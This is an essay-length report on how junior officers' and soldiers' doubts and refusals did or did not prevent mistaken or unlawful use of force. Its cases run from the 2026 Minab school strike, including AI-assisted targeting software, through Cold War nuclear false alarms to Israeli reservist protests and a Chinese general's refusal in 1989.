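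### Minab, February 2026

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war with Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. Airwars (2026), a group that tracks civilian casualties, estimates that at least 157 people died, most of them children. Iranian state media reported 182 deaths. US officials have told reporters that the missiles were American, but the government hasn't formally accepted responsibility.

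The school was once part of a neighbouring Revolutionary Guard base. Anyone comparing satellite pictures could have seen it change. According to an analysis in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), separate entrances appeared between mid-2015 and early 2016, and a play area was visible on Google Earth as early as 2017.

In 2019 an American analyst noticed the changes but recorded them in a tool that wasn't linked to the official target database, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises reporting by the Los Angeles Times. That database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual updates, and its replacement is years late. Staff reviewed the building several times in the following years, but nobody corrected the entry.

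It isn't clear how explicit the analyst was. *Pentagon stays quiet about attack on Iranian school* (Frankel, 2026) reports that an official told the Associated Press the analyst had identified the building as a school. The Decoder mentions only a note about changes at the site. The difference matters because identifying a building as a school should take it off a target list, while a note about changes is only a reason to check the site again. Either way, the official said, the people who developed the target didn't know it was a school.

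Senior commanders knew that much of their intelligence was old, according to CNN's sources. Reed (2026) writes in *US Commanders ‘Bypassed Warnings’ on School Massacre* that they received messages saying the information behind the target list "needed to be re-vetted". The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) adds that the target-development software also contained alerts. Two of the sources said commanders bypassed the warnings for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets at the start of the war. CNN's Cohen reports in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that they also thought this had contributed directly to the strike.

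The 2019 note was about one building, and the people choosing targets never saw it. The later warnings reached commanders, but seem to have been about the age of the intelligence, not about the school. A commander with hundreds of old entries and a war about to start could tell himself that most were probably still accurate. That might have been true, but it was a bad reason not to check. An alert on a screen is also easier to dismiss than an analyst in the room waiting for an answer.

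The Decoder describes target vetting, an optional procedure for checking the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official thought it unthinkable that a commander would skip it on the first day of a campaign. It's unclear whether anyone asked for it here.

### What the unpublished inquiry found

In September 2026 Bloomberg described the Pentagon's internal investigation, citing officials who knew about it. Kalinin's *Провал разведки и технологий* (2026) summarised that account for the Ukrainian outlet Focus. Military planners were using Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines data from more than 150 sources. Some staff at Central Command, which ran the campaign, expected Maven to detect outdated or contradictory intelligence automatically. An analyst who believes this has less reason to look for problems or raise doubts.

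Central Command had also cut its team for reducing civilian harm from ten people to one, and nobody from the team checked the site before the strike. A separate Pentagon office had been updating the lists of schools, hospitals and other places that forces must not hit. Wes Bryant, who worked there, told the Associated Press that the updates stopped when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office. Bryant said the lists were well known to be out of date. We can't know whether a full team would have checked this building, but people with that job were the most likely to ask what it was.

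The aftermath of the strike may discourage others from raising doubts. The Defense Intelligence Agency normally reviews noteworthy strikes in detail, but by early July nobody had ordered a review of this one. CNN's sources blamed an episode from the year before, when the agency's assessment of strikes on Iranian nuclear sites contradicted President Trump's claims. Hegseth and the White House were angry, and the agency's director later lost his job. Another official told CNN that the independent investigation had replaced the usual review.

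*Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) describes a Bloomberg report that Pentagon officials intended to withhold the investigation report until after the November midterm elections. There has been no sign of its release since the vote. For now, most of what we know about the warnings comes from anonymous officials, some of whom may be trying to shift blame to another office.

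### How much was AI to blame?

There is a strong argument that people were at fault. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reports that the compound probably came from a list of targets that human analysts compiled over decades. The analysts missed changes to the site or failed to put them in the database. AI might have prevented the strike, because software can compare thousands of old and new satellite pictures. Even a simple internet search would have found the school. Palantir denies responsibility for the data customers put into Maven and says there is no evidence that its software caused the strike.

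Other accounts give AI a larger role. According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), Bloomberg reported that the AI system Maven had recommended the site as a target. David Petraeus, a retired US general, said in October that he believed a human made the final decision. He is probably right, but the software could still have contributed to the mistake, because a person shown a recommendation based on a bad record may approve it without checking.

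These accounts can be reconciled, since analysts could have put the wrong entry in the database years ago and Maven could then have recommended it. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that Anthropic's language model Claude works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest, but doesn't directly create targets. None of this shows that an AI system mistook a school for a base.

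AI could also have contributed by speeding up the process. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that American and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with Maven's help. Former officials told O'Connor that the systems had largely worked as programmed, and that the people behind them may have been unable to keep up. On current evidence, the basic error was the old record. The software most plausibly contributed through this added speed and by making some staff think that a person or a system had already checked.

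### Would bolder juniors have prevented these strikes?

Bolder junior analysts would probably have helped most in Uruzgan. A screener could have written, "These may be families. Tell the ground commander we don't think they are attacking." The pilot might still have kept that message to himself, but it would have been harder to soften to "early teens".

In Kabul, the clearest warning from outside came when there was almost no time left. In Minab, the analyst had recorded the change seven years before the strike, but two databases were not connected, and training in graded assertiveness does not address that problem.

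An approver at the end of such a process could intend to refuse any strike on a school and still approve this one, because her screen would label the school a naval base. Her courage would matter more if the software showed her when the target was last checked and any disagreement among analysts, and if she could withhold approval until someone checked again.

A firm rule can make it easier to withhold approval. The air controller in Uruzgan told McHale that he would have had to refuse an order to clear a strike on a high-value individual without permission from higher up. His refusal was hypothetical, but he could have cited a rule to support it, while the screeners had only their judgement. A rule blocking any target whose intelligence was more than a year old would have given an approver in the Iran war something similar to cite.

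### Strikes that a doubt prevented

All three strikes went ahead and killed civilians, so they can't show how often a warning works. Recordings from crashed aircraft have the same limitation. If an analyst says "I think that's a school" and the commander cancels the strike, there is usually nothing to investigate, and often nobody finds out whether the analyst was right.

Some mistaken strikes are missing too. Many journalists were in Kabul and could visit Ahmadi's family, but Zenko estimated that 350 to 400 similar strikes in Pakistan alone had no public documentary evidence. We also don't know how often analysts raised doubts about people who really were fighters. A commander needs to know this to judge how much weight to give a doubt, and we can't learn it from three disasters chosen because the doubters turned out to be right.

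Teams under fire from a compound had sometimes asked Kandahar for permission to bomb it, and the commander there had approved some requests and refused others. Gregory mentions this only in passing and doesn't say whether a junior's advice led to any of the refusals.

A clearer example comes from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Australian newspapers reported in 2004 that the country's fighter pilots had broken off about 40 bombing runs, often because what they saw at the target didn't match the intelligence from their briefing. Unlike the screeners in Florida, these pilots could see the target for themselves and could stop the attack by not releasing the bomb.

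Even in Uruzgan, the Los Angeles Times reported, the helicopter crew stopped firing when they noticed brightly coloured clothing, a sign that women and children were below. They had already hit the vehicles by then, but because they were close to the target, they could act on their doubt without sending it through a chat room or persuading a pilot in Nevada to repeat it.

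## Why did some Cold War officers doubt a warning or a launch order?

Stanislav Petrov was a lieutenant colonel in the Soviet Air Defense Forces. Like the screeners in Florida, his job was to tell others what a sensor seemed to show. In the early hours of 26 September 1983, he was on duty at a command centre near Moscow that watched American missile fields by satellite. A siren sounded, and the computers indicated that five nuclear missiles were on their way. WGBH's *Stanislav Petrov, the Man Who Saved the World, Dies at 77* (2017) notes that Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier, killing all 269 people aboard.

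Petrov correctly decided that the alarm was false. He and a few other Cold War officers nearly all doubted that an attack or an order was real, although people often cite them as proof that a human being will say no when it matters most. Harold Hering, an American trainee, instead asked how he would know whether a real order was lawful, and the Air Force removed him.

### Petrov's telephone call

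Petrov reasoned that a real American attack would begin with many more than five missiles, and he didn't trust the satellites, according to Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm*. The best evidence was that ground radar showed no missiles, but radar could detect them only some minutes after launch, so the lack of a detection meant little at first. The argument about numbers was weaker than it sounds, because an accidental launch or a small strike on Soviet headquarters might also have involved five missiles.

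Petrov phoned his superiors and insisted that the alarm was false. He couldn't have kept it from them, because the computer sent it up the chain of command automatically. NTI's *Russian systems show several missiles inbound from the United States* instead repeats the popular version, in which he decided not to tell them.

He couldn't have launched anything, either. At least three higher levels of command had to assess the warning, ending with the General Staff. Soviet plans at the time called for retaliation only after nuclear weapons had exploded on Soviet soil. On a warning alone, the General Staff would probably only have issued a preliminary command to ready its forces, and somebody would probably have recognised the mistake before then.

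Petrov's decision still took courage. The system's designers were proud that computers judged the signals instead of people, so he was contradicting a machine that was supposed to judge them better than he could. He didn't know what his superiors would do if he confirmed the attack, and nobody knows now. But he was reporting an error to people who had good reason to hope he was right.

Petrov later said that his superiors praised him at first and then reprimanded him for not filling in his log during the alarm. He thought they couldn't reward him without drawing attention to the people responsible for the faulty system. He left the military the following year.

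### Two false attacks on America

The United States also had false alarms. On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the joint US–Canadian command that watches for attacks on North America, showed a massive Soviet strike. The same picture appeared at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the nuclear bombers and land-based missiles. Software that simulated an attack had got into the live warning system. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), ten fighters took off, as did the plane from which the president would direct a nuclear war, without him aboard. Officers called off the alert because neither the radars nor the satellites showed any missiles. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* adds that some people were sceptical from the start because tensions with Moscow were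 low.

Hart and Goldwater (1980) investigated the next failure for the US Senate in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*. At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, SAC's display showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States, and 18 seconds later it showed more. SAC's staff phoned NORAD, which had no sign of any launch. The display cleared, then showed land-based missiles coming. Later the Pentagon's display showed a different attack.

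Within minutes every command post had concluded that the data were wrong. The sensors had detected nothing, the reported missiles didn't follow any sequence that a real attack would, and the command posts were seeing different numbers. A faulty chip had caused the error. NORAD constantly sent messages reporting zero missiles to check that its lines were working, and the chip was randomly replacing some of the zeros with 2s.

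The officers could check the sensors only because data from the satellites and from the radar that detects submarine-launched missiles went directly to each command post as well as through NORAD. If everything had come through NORAD, SAC would have had only the false display. The phone call also helped, because NORAD couldn't see at the time what its own equipment was sending to the other command posts.

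The military response continued even after officers knew the alarm was false. SAC's duty controller had sent bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines soon after the first indication of an attack. The Pentagon's duty officer then called a higher-level conference to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. The conference set off more preparations, and an airborne command post in the Pacific took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that no attack was coming. The episode lasted about half an hour. Three days later, while NORAD was trying to reproduce the fault, the false warning reappeared and SAC sent its crews to their aircraft again.

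Hart and Goldwater call SAC's response prudent. They have a point, since bombers would have only minutes to escape a real attack, and starting the engines commits nobody to war. But SAC had instructed its duty officer to alert the crews at any indication of an attack, which left little room for judgement. It later told him, under most conditions, to check the warning against direct sensor data first. Defense Secretary Harold Brown told President Carter in a memo, which the National Security Archive has published, that the command centres now also kept voice lines open to one another so they could quickly identify false displays.

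Robert Gates, a later defence secretary, wrote that Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, got a call at three in the morning reporting 250 Soviet missiles, then another reporting 2,200. In his account, Brzezinski was a minute from phoning the president when he learned in a third call that other warning systems had detected nothing. The National Security Archive's 2012 account dates this to November 1979, while Kimball (2019) dates it to 3 June 1980. Notes that Brzezinski's military assistant took at the time, published in 2020, raise doubts about whether the calls happened.

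If Gates's account is right, Brzezinski believed the warning and was convinced that the United States had to hit back. It helped that he had asked for confirmation before waking Carter, and the correction arrived while he was waiting.

### Aboard submarine B-59

Vasili Arkhipov is famous for refusing to approve the firing of a nuclear torpedo. On 27 October 1962, at the height of the Cuban Missile Crisis, American ships and aircraft were hunting the Soviet submarine B-59. In the best-known version, which Peace News recounts, the captain, Valentin Savitsky, needed the consent of both Arkhipov and the political officer to fire, and Arkhipov refused.

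The evidence that Arkhipov was asked for his approval and refused is poor. The story comes from Vadim Orlov, who led the radio intercept unit on board, but his recollection in Mozgovoi's book *The Cuban Samba of the Quartet of Foxtrots* is milder. In it, Savitsky shouts that the war may already have started and orders his crew to ready the torpedo. He then consults Arkhipov and the political officer, calms down and decides to surface. Orlov doesn't mention a vote or a veto there.

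Other veterans said the dangerous moment came after the submarine had surfaced. The National Security Archive (2022) gives the account of Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another submarine in the same brigade. When Savitsky climbed to the conning tower, searchlights, low-flying aircraft and gunfire convinced him that he was under attack. He called for an urgent dive and for the nuclear torpedo, but he couldn't get below quickly because a signalling officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway. Arkhipov, still on the tower, saw that the Americans were signalling, not attacking. He called Savitsky back and calmed him down, and the order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo.

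Ketov wasn't aboard B-59. Orlov and two other officers whose accounts support the story were aboard, but none of them saw what happened on the tower. Savitsky died before the story came out. Arkhipov spoke about it publicly only once, in 1997, and he was plainly unhappy that a journalist had revealed it. He described the lights and the gunfire, and said that a captain in that position could have dived and assumed he was at war. He didn't say that Savitsky had called for the torpedo, and he claimed no credit. The commanders' own report from December 1962 mentions no incident on B-59.

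A frightening incident probably did happen, and Arkhipov probably helped to end it, but there is no good evidence that he refused an order. He was chief of staff of the four-submarine brigade, so he could interrupt the captain, Savitsky, without crossing a steep authority gradient. In Ketov's version, he also told Savitsky something that Savitsky would have wanted to know.

### A launch order on Okinawa

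John Bordne was a US airman on Okinawa, in a crew responsible for four nuclear cruise missiles. He says his crew received an order to launch them before dawn on 28 October 1962, when it was still 27 October in the Atlantic and B-59 had not yet surfaced. Tovish (2015) tells his story at length in *The Okinawa Missiles of October*.

In Bordne's account, a major ended a routine radio message with coded instructions for eight crews to launch 32 missiles, and all the codes matched. Captain William Bassett, who led Bordne's crew, was suspicious. The military was supposed to go to its highest state of alert before launching, and it hadn't. Three of his four targets weren't in the Soviet Union, which made no sense to the crew. The crew also hadn't felt any explosions, so Okinawa didn't seem to be under attack.

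Bassett pretended the message had been unclear and asked to hear it again, hoping somebody would notice the mistake. The major repeated it unchanged. Meanwhile, a lieutenant whose targets were all in the Soviet Union had told his crew to go ahead, and Bassett ordered another officer to have the lieutenant shot if he tried to launch without authorisation. Finally, Bassett telephoned the major and told him either to raise the alert level or to cancel the launch. The major cancelled it. If this account is true, it supports graded assertiveness, because the major responded only after Bassett moved from a hint to a plain demand.

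Bordne's story of a nuclear close call in Okinawa in 1962 may well not be true. He heard only Bassett's end of the calls, and Bassett died in 2011. In *U.S. Veterans Reveal 1962 Nuclear Close Call Dodged in Okinawa*, Ota (2015) found a second veteran who confirmed the story, but only anonymously. In emails with Perkins, a veterans' organiser, the reporter Tritten mentioned about six people who thought it was false (Perkins and Tritten, 2015).

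Mindling, who worked on the same type of missile in Germany, gives the most detailed rebuttal in *Near Nuclear Launch* (2025). He found no record to support Bordne's claim that forces in the Pacific had reached the second-highest alert level, and he points out that these missiles stayed ready to launch at any alert level. If he is right, Bassett's main reason for doubt disappears. Carlo Croce, a launch officer on Okinawa from 1965, told Mindling that crews had no launch keys and didn't know their targets, which would remove another of Bassett's reasons. The story had also grown by the time it was published, since in the version Mindling first heard several years earlier, nobody threatened to shoot anyone.

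These objections don't settle the matter. Croce arrived more than two years after the crisis, and the launch keys Perkins remembered were on a different launch system. Mindling himself thinks something unusual may have happened that night. Bruce Blair, a former missile officer who later researched nuclear command, found the account plausible because he knew of other launch orders the military had sent by mistake. One went to the crew of a carrier aircraft in 1967, and SAC sent another in the early 1970s. But those orders failed the code check, so the crews had a standard reason to reject them. Bordne's crew would have had to doubt an order that passed every check, and no known document shows that they did.

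### What gave them room to doubt

| | Who doubted | What else they could check | How good is the evidence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet alarm, 1983 | A lieutenant colonel on duty | Radar, after some minutes | Good on what he did, weaker on what he prevented |
| US alarms, 1979 and 1980 | Duty officers and their commanders | Satellites, radar and other command posts | Good, with official records |
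| B-59, 1962 | The brigade's chief of staff | What the Americans were doing outside | Second-hand and conflicting |
| Okinawa, 1962 | The senior launch officer on shift | The alert level, the targets and the lack of explosions | One named witness, whom other veterans dispute |

In the two best-documented cases, officers who had doubts caught the error mainly because they could consult a source that the fault hadn't affected. This independence is easy to lose, for example when an approver checks a suspicious target on a second screen that draws on the same outdated database as the first.

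Expecting mistakes also helped officers doubt a warning. Petrov already distrusted his satellites, and American duty officers routinely dealt with false indications. But the same officers might have been less sceptical in a crisis. The political scientist Scott Sagan, as summarised by the National Security Archive, argues that the false alarms could have ended worse if tensions had been higher or if the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at the time. Savitsky had been hunted for hours and expected a war, so he took searchlights and warning shots for an attack.

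Even a short delay could be enough. On 3 June SAC's display soon cleared by itself, and on B-59 a blocked stairway may have given Arkhipov the moment he needed. These people only had to keep anyone from doing something irreversible until better information arrived, and they could do that without proving that the warning was false.

Their jobs also allowed them to use their own judgment. NORAD's commander had to decide whether the data showed a threat, so he could say "no" without defying anyone. Petrov had less freedom, but it was still normal for a duty officer to send an assessment up the chain of command. Everyone in the table also had their own life at stake, though the plank experiment suggests that this may matter less than one would think.

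### The question Major Hering asked

In 1973 Major Harold Hering, who had flown rescue helicopters in Vietnam, was training in California to launch nuclear missiles. The course covered the checks on launch crews in detail. Two officers had to decode an order separately and turn their keys at the same moment, and each carried a sidearm in case the other went rogue. When a class touched on striking first, Hering realised that nobody had mentioned any check on the president.

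After class, he asked the instructor, who told him to put the question in writing. In his letter, which he reads from in Radiolab's *Nukes* (2017), he wrote that he would turn his key if ordered to, but with "a conflict of conscience", because he would be relying on blind faith in one man's judgement.

About six days before graduation, the Air Force took Hering off the course. His superiors told him to have more faith in the country's leaders and said he had no need to know. A military judge offered to tear up the question and forget it, but Hering still wanted an answer. He asked for a different post, and the Air Force withheld his promotion to lieutenant colonel instead. After two years of appeals he had to leave and became a long-haul truck driver, according to Slate's *An Unsung Hero of the Nuclear Age* (2011). Decades later he said he had thought his actions were proper but had felt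 shame, and that he would ask the question again.

Hering never refused an order, and he had promised in writing to obey one. He wanted to know whether anyone would catch a mistake at the top, much as a first officer might ask what happens if the captain falls ill. The question was reasonable while Richard Nixon was president. Defense Secretary James Schlesinger reportedly told commanders to check with him before acting on any unusual order from Nixon. If so, he shared Hering's worry but was senior enough to act on it.

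The Air Force had a serious argument too. Nuclear deterrence works only if an enemy believes that the crews will launch, and crews who stop to debate the president's reasons weaken that belief. A junior officer underground, with a few minutes to act, is also badly placed to judge whether a war is lawful.

But the argument shows why the hierarchy could praise one kind of doubt and punish another. The officers who dismissed the false attack in June 1980 were protecting the system from a fault. Hart and Goldwater wrote approvingly that people had correctly evaluated the bad data and prevented any irrevocable reaction. Radar can show whether missiles are coming, but Hering was asking about an order that would pass every test his crew could apply, since nothing in a launch centre can show whether the president is sane.

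### Do people save us?

We would hear these stories whether or not people were a reliable last defence against faulty machines, which is the lesson usually drawn from them. If an officer wrongly confirmed an attack and started a nuclear war, few people would survive to write about it. If his superiors overruled him, the mistake would be an embarrassment that they had little reason to publicise. Petrov's story also survives because it is a good one, while most doubts about a warning are too routine for anyone to retell.

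Warnings were routine. According to the Senate report, American command posts held 147 conferences between January 1979 and June 1980 about detections that might have threatened North America, and another 3,703 about more harmless events. Only four incidents went to the next level, where officers formally assess a threat, and one of those involved real missiles the Soviet Union had launched in training. None reached the level that would have brought in the president.

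That record looks excellent, and it is much better evidence than a few stories of individual heroes, but the Soviets didn't attack in those eighteen months, so a rule of dismissing every warning would have done just as well. Hart and Goldwater themselves wondered whether the controllers could have dealt with a real attack that began with a burst of stray data. People weren't always the safeguard, either, since on the submarine B-59 the danger came from a frightened captain, and the American activity outside was real.

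It is even less clear how reliably missile crews would carry out an authentic order. There seems to be no public measurement of this, only indirect evidence. *An Unsung Hero of the Nuclear Age* describes a screening process that was supposed to weed out trainees who asked questions, and assumes that most of the rest would fire. Mindling writes that anyone who tried to prevent a genuine launch would have been treated as an enemy, with gunfire if necessary. Even Hering, who lost his career over his doubts, had said he would turn the key.

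We can't learn much more from drills about how crews would respond to a real order, because a crew that suspects a drill has no reason to refuse. To find out, the Air Force would have to convince crews that they were about to kill millions of people.

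## What happens when soldiers refuse together?

Major Hering asked his question alone, and the Air Force could easily train someone else to turn the key. Replacing a whole group of skilled people is harder. The best-known modern examples of group refusal come from Israel, which has a small standing army and relies on its reservists in wartime, as DW notes. Groups of reservists have publicly challenged the government several times since 2003, and the table below compares four of those challenges.

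The reservists made four different kinds of challenge, though people often call them all refusals. A pilot can disobey orders to fly a class of missions, such as bombing cities, and stay available for everything else. The other three don't involve disobeying an order. A reservist can stop volunteering for duty that nobody has ordered, threaten to stop unless the government changes course, or petition for a different policy while continuing to serve.

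| | Who | What they said | Kind of act | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 27 air force pilots, 9 of them active | They wouldn't attack populated areas in the occupied territories | Refusing a class of missions | The air force dismissed active signers who didn't retract |
| 2014 | 43 intelligence reservists | They wouldn't work against Palestinians | Refusing a class of missions | Their unit expelled them |
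| 2023 | Over 1,100 air force reservists | They would stop volunteering if parliament weakened the courts | Threatening to stop, which some then did | Parliament passed the law |
| 2025 | About 950 air force reservists and retirees, about 10% of them active | The government should free the hostages even if that ended the war | Petitioning | The air force announced the dismissal of active signers |

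### The pilots' letter of 2003

Scoop's *Israeli Air Force Pilots Refuse to Attack* has the text of the 2003 letter to Dan Halutz, the air force commander. The pilots promised to keep flying "every mission in defense of the state of Israel", but refused to take part in attacks on civilian population centres, which they called illegal and immoral. One signer was Brigadier General Yiftah Spector, who had helped bomb Iraq's nuclear reactor and still taught at the flight school.

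For most of the pilots, the turning point had come the year before, when the air force dropped a one-ton bomb on the home of Salah Shehade, a Hamas military leader. It killed 14 other people, most of them children. McGreal (2003), in *Israeli pilots’ revolt ruffles feathers*, quotes a captain who reasoned that anyone could have predicted what such a bomb would do to the surrounding buildings, so somebody must have accepted those deaths. The pilots no longer saw the deaths as an error that better information would have prevented. Halutz denied that the air force had intended to harm civilians.

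He suspended the nine active signers from flying and had their base commanders summon them for talks, Israel National News reported. Within about two months the air force had dismissed those who stood by the letter. By then more than 30 pilots had endorsed it, but four had withdrawn their support. One of the four flew for the airline El Al, which had threatened to fire him, and another had already lost his civilian job.

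The letter didn't stop the strikes. In October missiles fired at a car in Gaza's Nuseirat refugee camp killed 14 civilians. The air force could carry on because, according to Halutz, only two of the signers served in units that might fly such missions.

Some of the signers said that "gray refusal" was already widespread, and that dozens of pilots avoided assassination missions through private arrangements with their squadron commanders. If so, quiet refusal was more common than open refusal, as it had been among the policemen at Józefów. The arrangements suited the pilots, who kept their careers, and the commanders, who could send somebody else.

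Other elite soldiers followed. Dawn's *Israeli commandos turn to dissent* (2004) describes a letter from 13 members of Sayeret Matkal, the army's most prestigious commando unit, who refused to serve in what they called the oppression of Palestinians.

### Intelligence reservists in 2014

Unit 8200 intercepts communications for Israeli military intelligence. In September 2014, a few weeks after a 50-day war in Gaza, 43 of its reservists wrote to Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu and the heads of the army. Ten were officers, according to JTA's *43 Israeli intelligence reservists vow to stop spying on Palestinians* (2014). They refused to take part in actions against Palestinians, saying the intelligence they gathered harmed innocent people and served political persecution.

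Because the signers supplied information that others acted on, their role was more like an approver's than a pilot's role is. In Ynet's *Intel troops*, one signer complained that pilots say they only carry out orders and intelligence staff say they only pass on information, so "everyone shirks responsibility". Caspar and colleagues looked in the laboratory for the same weakened sense of responsibility that the signers had noticed in their unit.

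The army promised disciplinary action. The Forward's *Israel Unit Boots Veterans Who Refused To Spy on Palestinians* reports that in January 2015 the unit's commander barred all 43 signers from serving in it. No public evidence suggests that the unit collected less intelligence as a result. Brookings' *Israeli Intelligence Veterans Refusal Letter* describes the letter as much less important to Israeli society than the earlier ones from pilots and ground troops, though it broke a taboo on discussing intelligence work in public.

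### A threat to stop volunteering in 2023

The largest of these challenges was over domestic politics rather than how the army used force. In 2023 Netanyahu's government set out to limit the power of the Supreme Court. That July, more than 1,100 air force reservists, over 400 of them pilots, announced that they would suspend their volunteer service if parliament passed a law that stopped the court from striking down government decisions as unreasonable.

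The threat to stop volunteering was serious because experienced Israeli aircrew often volunteer for far more duty than the law requires, and pilots who stop training soon lose their readiness for combat. Aircrew could carry out the threat without disobeying an order, so there was little to prosecute.

Parliament passed the law on 24 July anyway, and some reservists stopped volunteering. Earlier threats may have had more effect. In March the defence minister warned that the dispute was endangering national security. Netanyahu fired him, which brought huge crowds onto the streets and set off a general strike. Two days after the warning, Netanyahu paused the legislation, but with so much other pressure on him, we can't tell how much the reservists contributed to that decision.

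After Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October, the protest groups told their members to report for duty. The Supreme Court struck down the law in January 2024, by eight votes to seven.

### A petition that officials called a refusal

In April 2025, about 950 current and former air force personnel published a letter as a full-page newspaper advertisement, urging the Israeli government to make a deal for the hostages still in Gaza, even if that meant ending the war. A poll cited in JTA's *Israeli reservists are discharged after hundreds call for release of hostages* (2025) found that two-thirds of Israelis had the same priority. One signer said the letter was not a call to refuse (Zitun and Ganot, *Air Force reservists who signed letter against continuing war to be removed*), and the Jewish Chronicle (2025) confirms that the text contained no such call.

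The air force commander nevertheless announced that he would dismiss every active reservist who had signed. The official reply was that "refusal to serve is refusal to serve", even when people don't say so outright. Some of the press also treated the letter as a refusal to serve. i24NEWS's *IDF kicks out reservist pilots who signed letter threatening to shirk duty* described a threat that the letter didn't make.

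The dismissals seem to have backfired. Thousands of reservists and veterans signed further petitions (Dayan, Kubovich and Peleg, 2025, *Thousands of Israeli reservists & veterans back Air Force letter*). Army sources told The Jewish Independent that the punishment had encouraged people to sign (*Thousands of Israeli soldiers call for end to war in Gaza*). The war still continued for another six months, until the United States brokered a ceasefire in October.

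The government has since become stricter. In July 2026 Defence Minister Israel Katz barred Omri Ronen from reserve duty after Ronen said he would refuse it as a political protest. Ronen was a leader of the 2023 protests and had joined an opposition party. In his letter, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Omri Ronen banned from IDF reserve service by defense minister*, Katz also ruled out reserve duty for anyone who publicly "speaks out against military service".

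Soldiers continue to petition, sometimes to ask for orders rather than to refuse them. In August 2026, hundreds of reservists urged the chief of staff to "root out Jewish terrorism" in the West Bank (Ganot, 2026, *Hundreds of IDF reservists urge IDF chief to ‘root out Jewish terrorism’*). They accused the army's leaders of leaving troops without the tools to stop violent settlers.

Reservists who quietly stay away may matter more than any of the letters, but they are hard to count. DW reported in 2025 that many reservists weren't turning up, for various reasons, and that nobody outside the army knew how many. *Israel's reservists are still reporting for duty* (Heimann, 2026) describes an impressive turnout that hides exhausted families and depleted units.

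### Why pilots have leverage

A fighter pilot takes years to train, so an air force that loses a few hundred can't replace them before the next war. The army can teach almost anyone a checkpoint conscript's job in a few months, and if a clerk won't sign a detention form, the clerk at the next desk usually can.

Pilots also have prestige. By early 2004 hundreds of Israeli soldiers had refused to serve in the occupied territories, yet a refusal by 27 pilots caused a bigger shock. It is much harder to call a man who bombed Iraq's reactor a coward than it is to call an unknown private one.

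Reservists also have some independence, because they have civilian incomes and can legally withhold any voluntary part of their service. But their civilian employers can punish them, as happened to the El Al pilot.

Finally, they know one another. Squadrons train together for decades. Veterans of Unit 8200 maintain a social and business network in Israel's technology industry, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Israeli intelligence reservists decry treatment of Palestinians* (2014). These ties make it easier to find the first ally, who made such a difference in Asch's experiments. A reservist without such a group may see few good options. In *I refuse to serve*, Bregman recalls telling a journalist early in the Palestinian uprising of the late 1980s that he would refuse duty in the occupied territories. He was a major with combat experience, but he emigrated to England to avoid prison.

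Refusers' leverage depends on how many of the people who can do a particular job refuse it. The 2003 signers were famous, but hardly any of them flew the missions they were refusing. The 2023 group was large enough to threaten the air force's readiness. Approvers would have this leverage only if their work needed rare skills, or if most of them refused at once and nobody else had the authority to sign.

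### The general who refused alone

Even a senior officer can be easy to replace. In May 1989, Major General Xu Qinxian commanded the 38th Group Army, one of China's most prestigious units, with about 70,000 troops. Students had occupied Tiananmen Square in Beijing for weeks, and the country's leaders had decided to impose martial law.

A six-hour video of Xu's secret court-martial appeared online in November 2025. Human Rights in China's *The Case of Xu Qinxian Resisting the Martial Law Order* (2025) gives a condensed English transcript. On 18 May 1989, Xu left hospital to receive his orders. He was to send 15,000 troops to Beijing within two days, with armoured vehicles and live ammunition. He asked what "other weapons" meant, and a superior told him heavy machine guns.

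Xu then objected that the protests were a political movement and needed a political solution. He said that if the army had to come, it should stay on the outskirts. He wanted the country's leaders to discuss the matter properly, and suggested that the legislature could too. The lines are clear in a battle, he said, but in Beijing "good people and bad people" would be mixed together. He told his superiors that they could appoint him and could also dismiss him.

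One general who was there testified that the room went silent for about a minute, according to The New York Times' *The Secret Trial of the General Who Refused to Attack Tiananmen Square* (2025).

But Xu didn't try to stop his army. Under pressure, he telephoned its political commissar, passed on the order, and added that he wouldn't command the operation himself. He told the court that the unit should carry out the order, and that only he was unwilling to take part. As a defendant, Xu had good reason to say that he hadn't obstructed anyone, but the commissar also testified that Xu had passed on the order. The next day, after a fellow officer pleaded with him, Xu agreed to go with the troops if they entered Beijing, but by then his superiors no longer wanted him.

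They had more than two weeks to replace him before the killing began on the night of 3 June. Under a new commander, the 38th Army became notorious for its advance into the city, during which it shot bystanders as well as people who resisted. The court sentenced Xu to five years in prison. In 2011 he told a Hong Kong newspaper that he had no regrets.

Xu might have achieved more with allies, but the leadership made them hard to find. It seems to have summoned commanders one at a time and given the orders orally, and it cut off Xu's contact with his officers. It also had plenty of other troops. The historian Wu Renhua, interviewed in Cao's *The Historian of the Tiananmen Movement and the June Fourth Massacre* (2016), calculates that about 200,000 took part, from 14 group armies and several other units. Xu's 15,000 would have been less than a tenth of that total, though nearly a third of the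 50,000 the leaders planned to send first.

Other officers resisted less openly. In the second half of the interview, published by China Change, Wu says most of the 1st Tank Division stopped when crowds blocked the road, because its commander and political commissar weren't willing to smash through. Those regiments didn't reach the square until 5 June, after the massacre. The chief of staff, leading the division's other regiments, pushed on, and his tanks were among the first to arrive.

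The two leaders who stopped kept far more soldiers out of the killing than Xu did, because they were still in command when it happened. Their delay may not have saved many lives, since other units cleared the square without them. Stalling could be punished too. The commander and commissar of the 28th Group Army were both demoted and moved out of the combat forces for their passive resistance.

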